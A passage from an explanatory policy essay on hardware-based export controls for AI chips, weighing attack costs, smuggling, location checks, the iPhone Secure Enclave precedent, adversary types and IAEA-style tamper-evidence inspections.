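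The class break changes the result most for everyone else. If the method leaks, the owner of 100 chips can unlock them for almost nothing instead of paying $502,000 per chip. Rohlf therefore argues that the cost of an attack must rise at least in proportion to the number of chips, for example because the attacker needs special equipment to extract a different key from each one. Unique keys alone do not guarantee this, as Kuhn's attack on the DS5002FP showed.

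### Smuggling is cheaper

Someone who wants a few hundred unrestricted chips probably won't pay $50 million for research while smugglers sell chips without controls. Even if a smuggler charged double the legal price, the buyer would pay an extra $35,000 per chip, compared with several hundred thousand dollars per chip for the research. In January 2024 CNAS wrote that smuggling was already happening, and in December CNAS (2024) wrote that businesses were using shell companies to get around the export rules.

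Researchers disagree about how much chip smuggling there was. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* refers to evidence of large-scale diversion to controlled countries. Ansari quotes Belfield, who says most assessments found the smuggling "relatively small and insignificant". Both claims rely on older evidence.

Controls on new chips would make smuggling less attractive, because the buyer would have to unlock the chips as well as obtain them. But Rohlf warns that a control gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has one, since an adversary will choose the easiest source. Those chips include ones from China's own factories. A company could also rent chips abroad through a shell company, which a location check would not detect because the chips would be where they should be.

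Location checks still have an advantage over licences against smugglers. An attacker can defeat a licence just by making the chip ignore it. If they disable a location check, the chip stops responding, and the authorities can ask the original buyer where it is. To avoid suspicion, a smuggler has to keep sending correct responses for as long as anyone keeps checking. A location check can therefore be useful even if it is fairly easy to switch off, provided that somebody follows up when a chip stops responding.

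### Is the iPhone a success story?

According to Rohlf, CNAS pointed to Apple's Secure Enclave as a similar technology that works. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes it as a separate system inside the iPhone's main chip, with its own boot ROM, encryption circuit and protected memory. It is meant to keep users' data safe even if an attacker takes over the core of the phone's operating system. Rohlf agreed in 2024 that it had largely withstood attack in recent years.

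He objects that someone who breaks into an iPhone gains much less than someone who defeats a national export control, so he expects adversaries to spend far more on attacking AI chips. He concludes that designers should assume an adversary will find and use any flaw, and that the control must be nearly perfect to have long-term value.

Attackers have nevertheless put a lot of resources into hacking iPhones. Schneier on Security's *New iPhone Exploit Uses Four Zero-Days* (2024) describes a four-year spying campaign that infected dozens of phones, possibly thousands. Many belonged to employees of the Russian security company Kaspersky. The attackers combined four previously unknown flaws. One, in an undocumented hardware feature, let them get past the phone's memory protection. They did not have to break the Secure Enclave.

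The Secure Enclave is also a weak precedent because the device's owner wants it to work, a point Rohlf does not mention. It mainly protects the owner's data from other people, whereas an AI chip control has to restrict the chip's owner. The iPhone feature that most resembles such a control is the block on unapproved apps, which CNAS also gives as an example. Hackers defeated it on the original iPhone within days, though Apple has greatly improved the iPhone's security since then.

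CNAS and Rohlf disagree less than the iPhone example suggests. CNAS says companies need to strengthen existing technology before anyone relies on it against an adversary, and recommends public prizes for finding flaws. Rohlf is right that an iPhone's record cannot simply carry over to AI chips. But "nearly perfect" is too strict a test for a control that only has to delay an attacker for a few years or raise the cost of each chip above the cost of smuggling one.

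### Three kinds of adversary

Ansari argues that asking whether a chip is "tamper-proof" is the wrong question, because the answer depends on the attacker:

- **Commercial companies** trying to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly look for flaws in software and licences. Properly enforced secure boot and signed firmware could stop many of them.
- **Well-funded groups outside government** could also use glitches and power measurements on selected chips.
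- **Governments** could open chips, alter their circuits and reverse-engineer the whole design. They could also try to insert a secret weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip.

Ansari doubts that Petrie's blocks have room for protection against the second group, since defences against power analysis take up space. This criticism is only partly right, because Petrie's main design checks signatures with a public key and so holds no secret that power measurements could reveal. But the blocks still need protection against glitches, and some of Petrie's alternative designs store secrets.

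Ansari also says governments could not plausibly alter thousands of chips one by one. That would probably be true of Petrie's design, but not of a control that takes six hours to defeat. A government could also open a few chips to find a cheaper attack, as pay-TV pirates did, and then use it on the rest without opening them.

Ansari recommends tamper evidence rather than complete tamper resistance against governments. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries are not secretly diverting nuclear material. A country could still alter its chips, but would risk leaving marks an inspector might find. CNAS also calls tamper evidence a promising and relatively feasible next step, and says it could be secure enough where occasional inspections are possible.

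This approach suits large fleets because inspectors can check a sample. If a country has altered 100 of its 10,000 chips, an inspector who examines 300 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If it has altered 1,000, examining 29 is enough for the same chance. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, since owners could otherwise move the evidence first. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act provides only for "periodic" audits.

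Inspection also has two limits. An attack that uses a glitch or a firmware flaw may leave no mark on the chip, so inspectors would need to test how the chip behaves as well as look at it. Inspectors can also examine only the chips that the owner lets them see. If a government openly refuses inspections, or smugglers have taken the chips to an unknown site, tamper evidence is useless and the chip has to resist the attack by itself.
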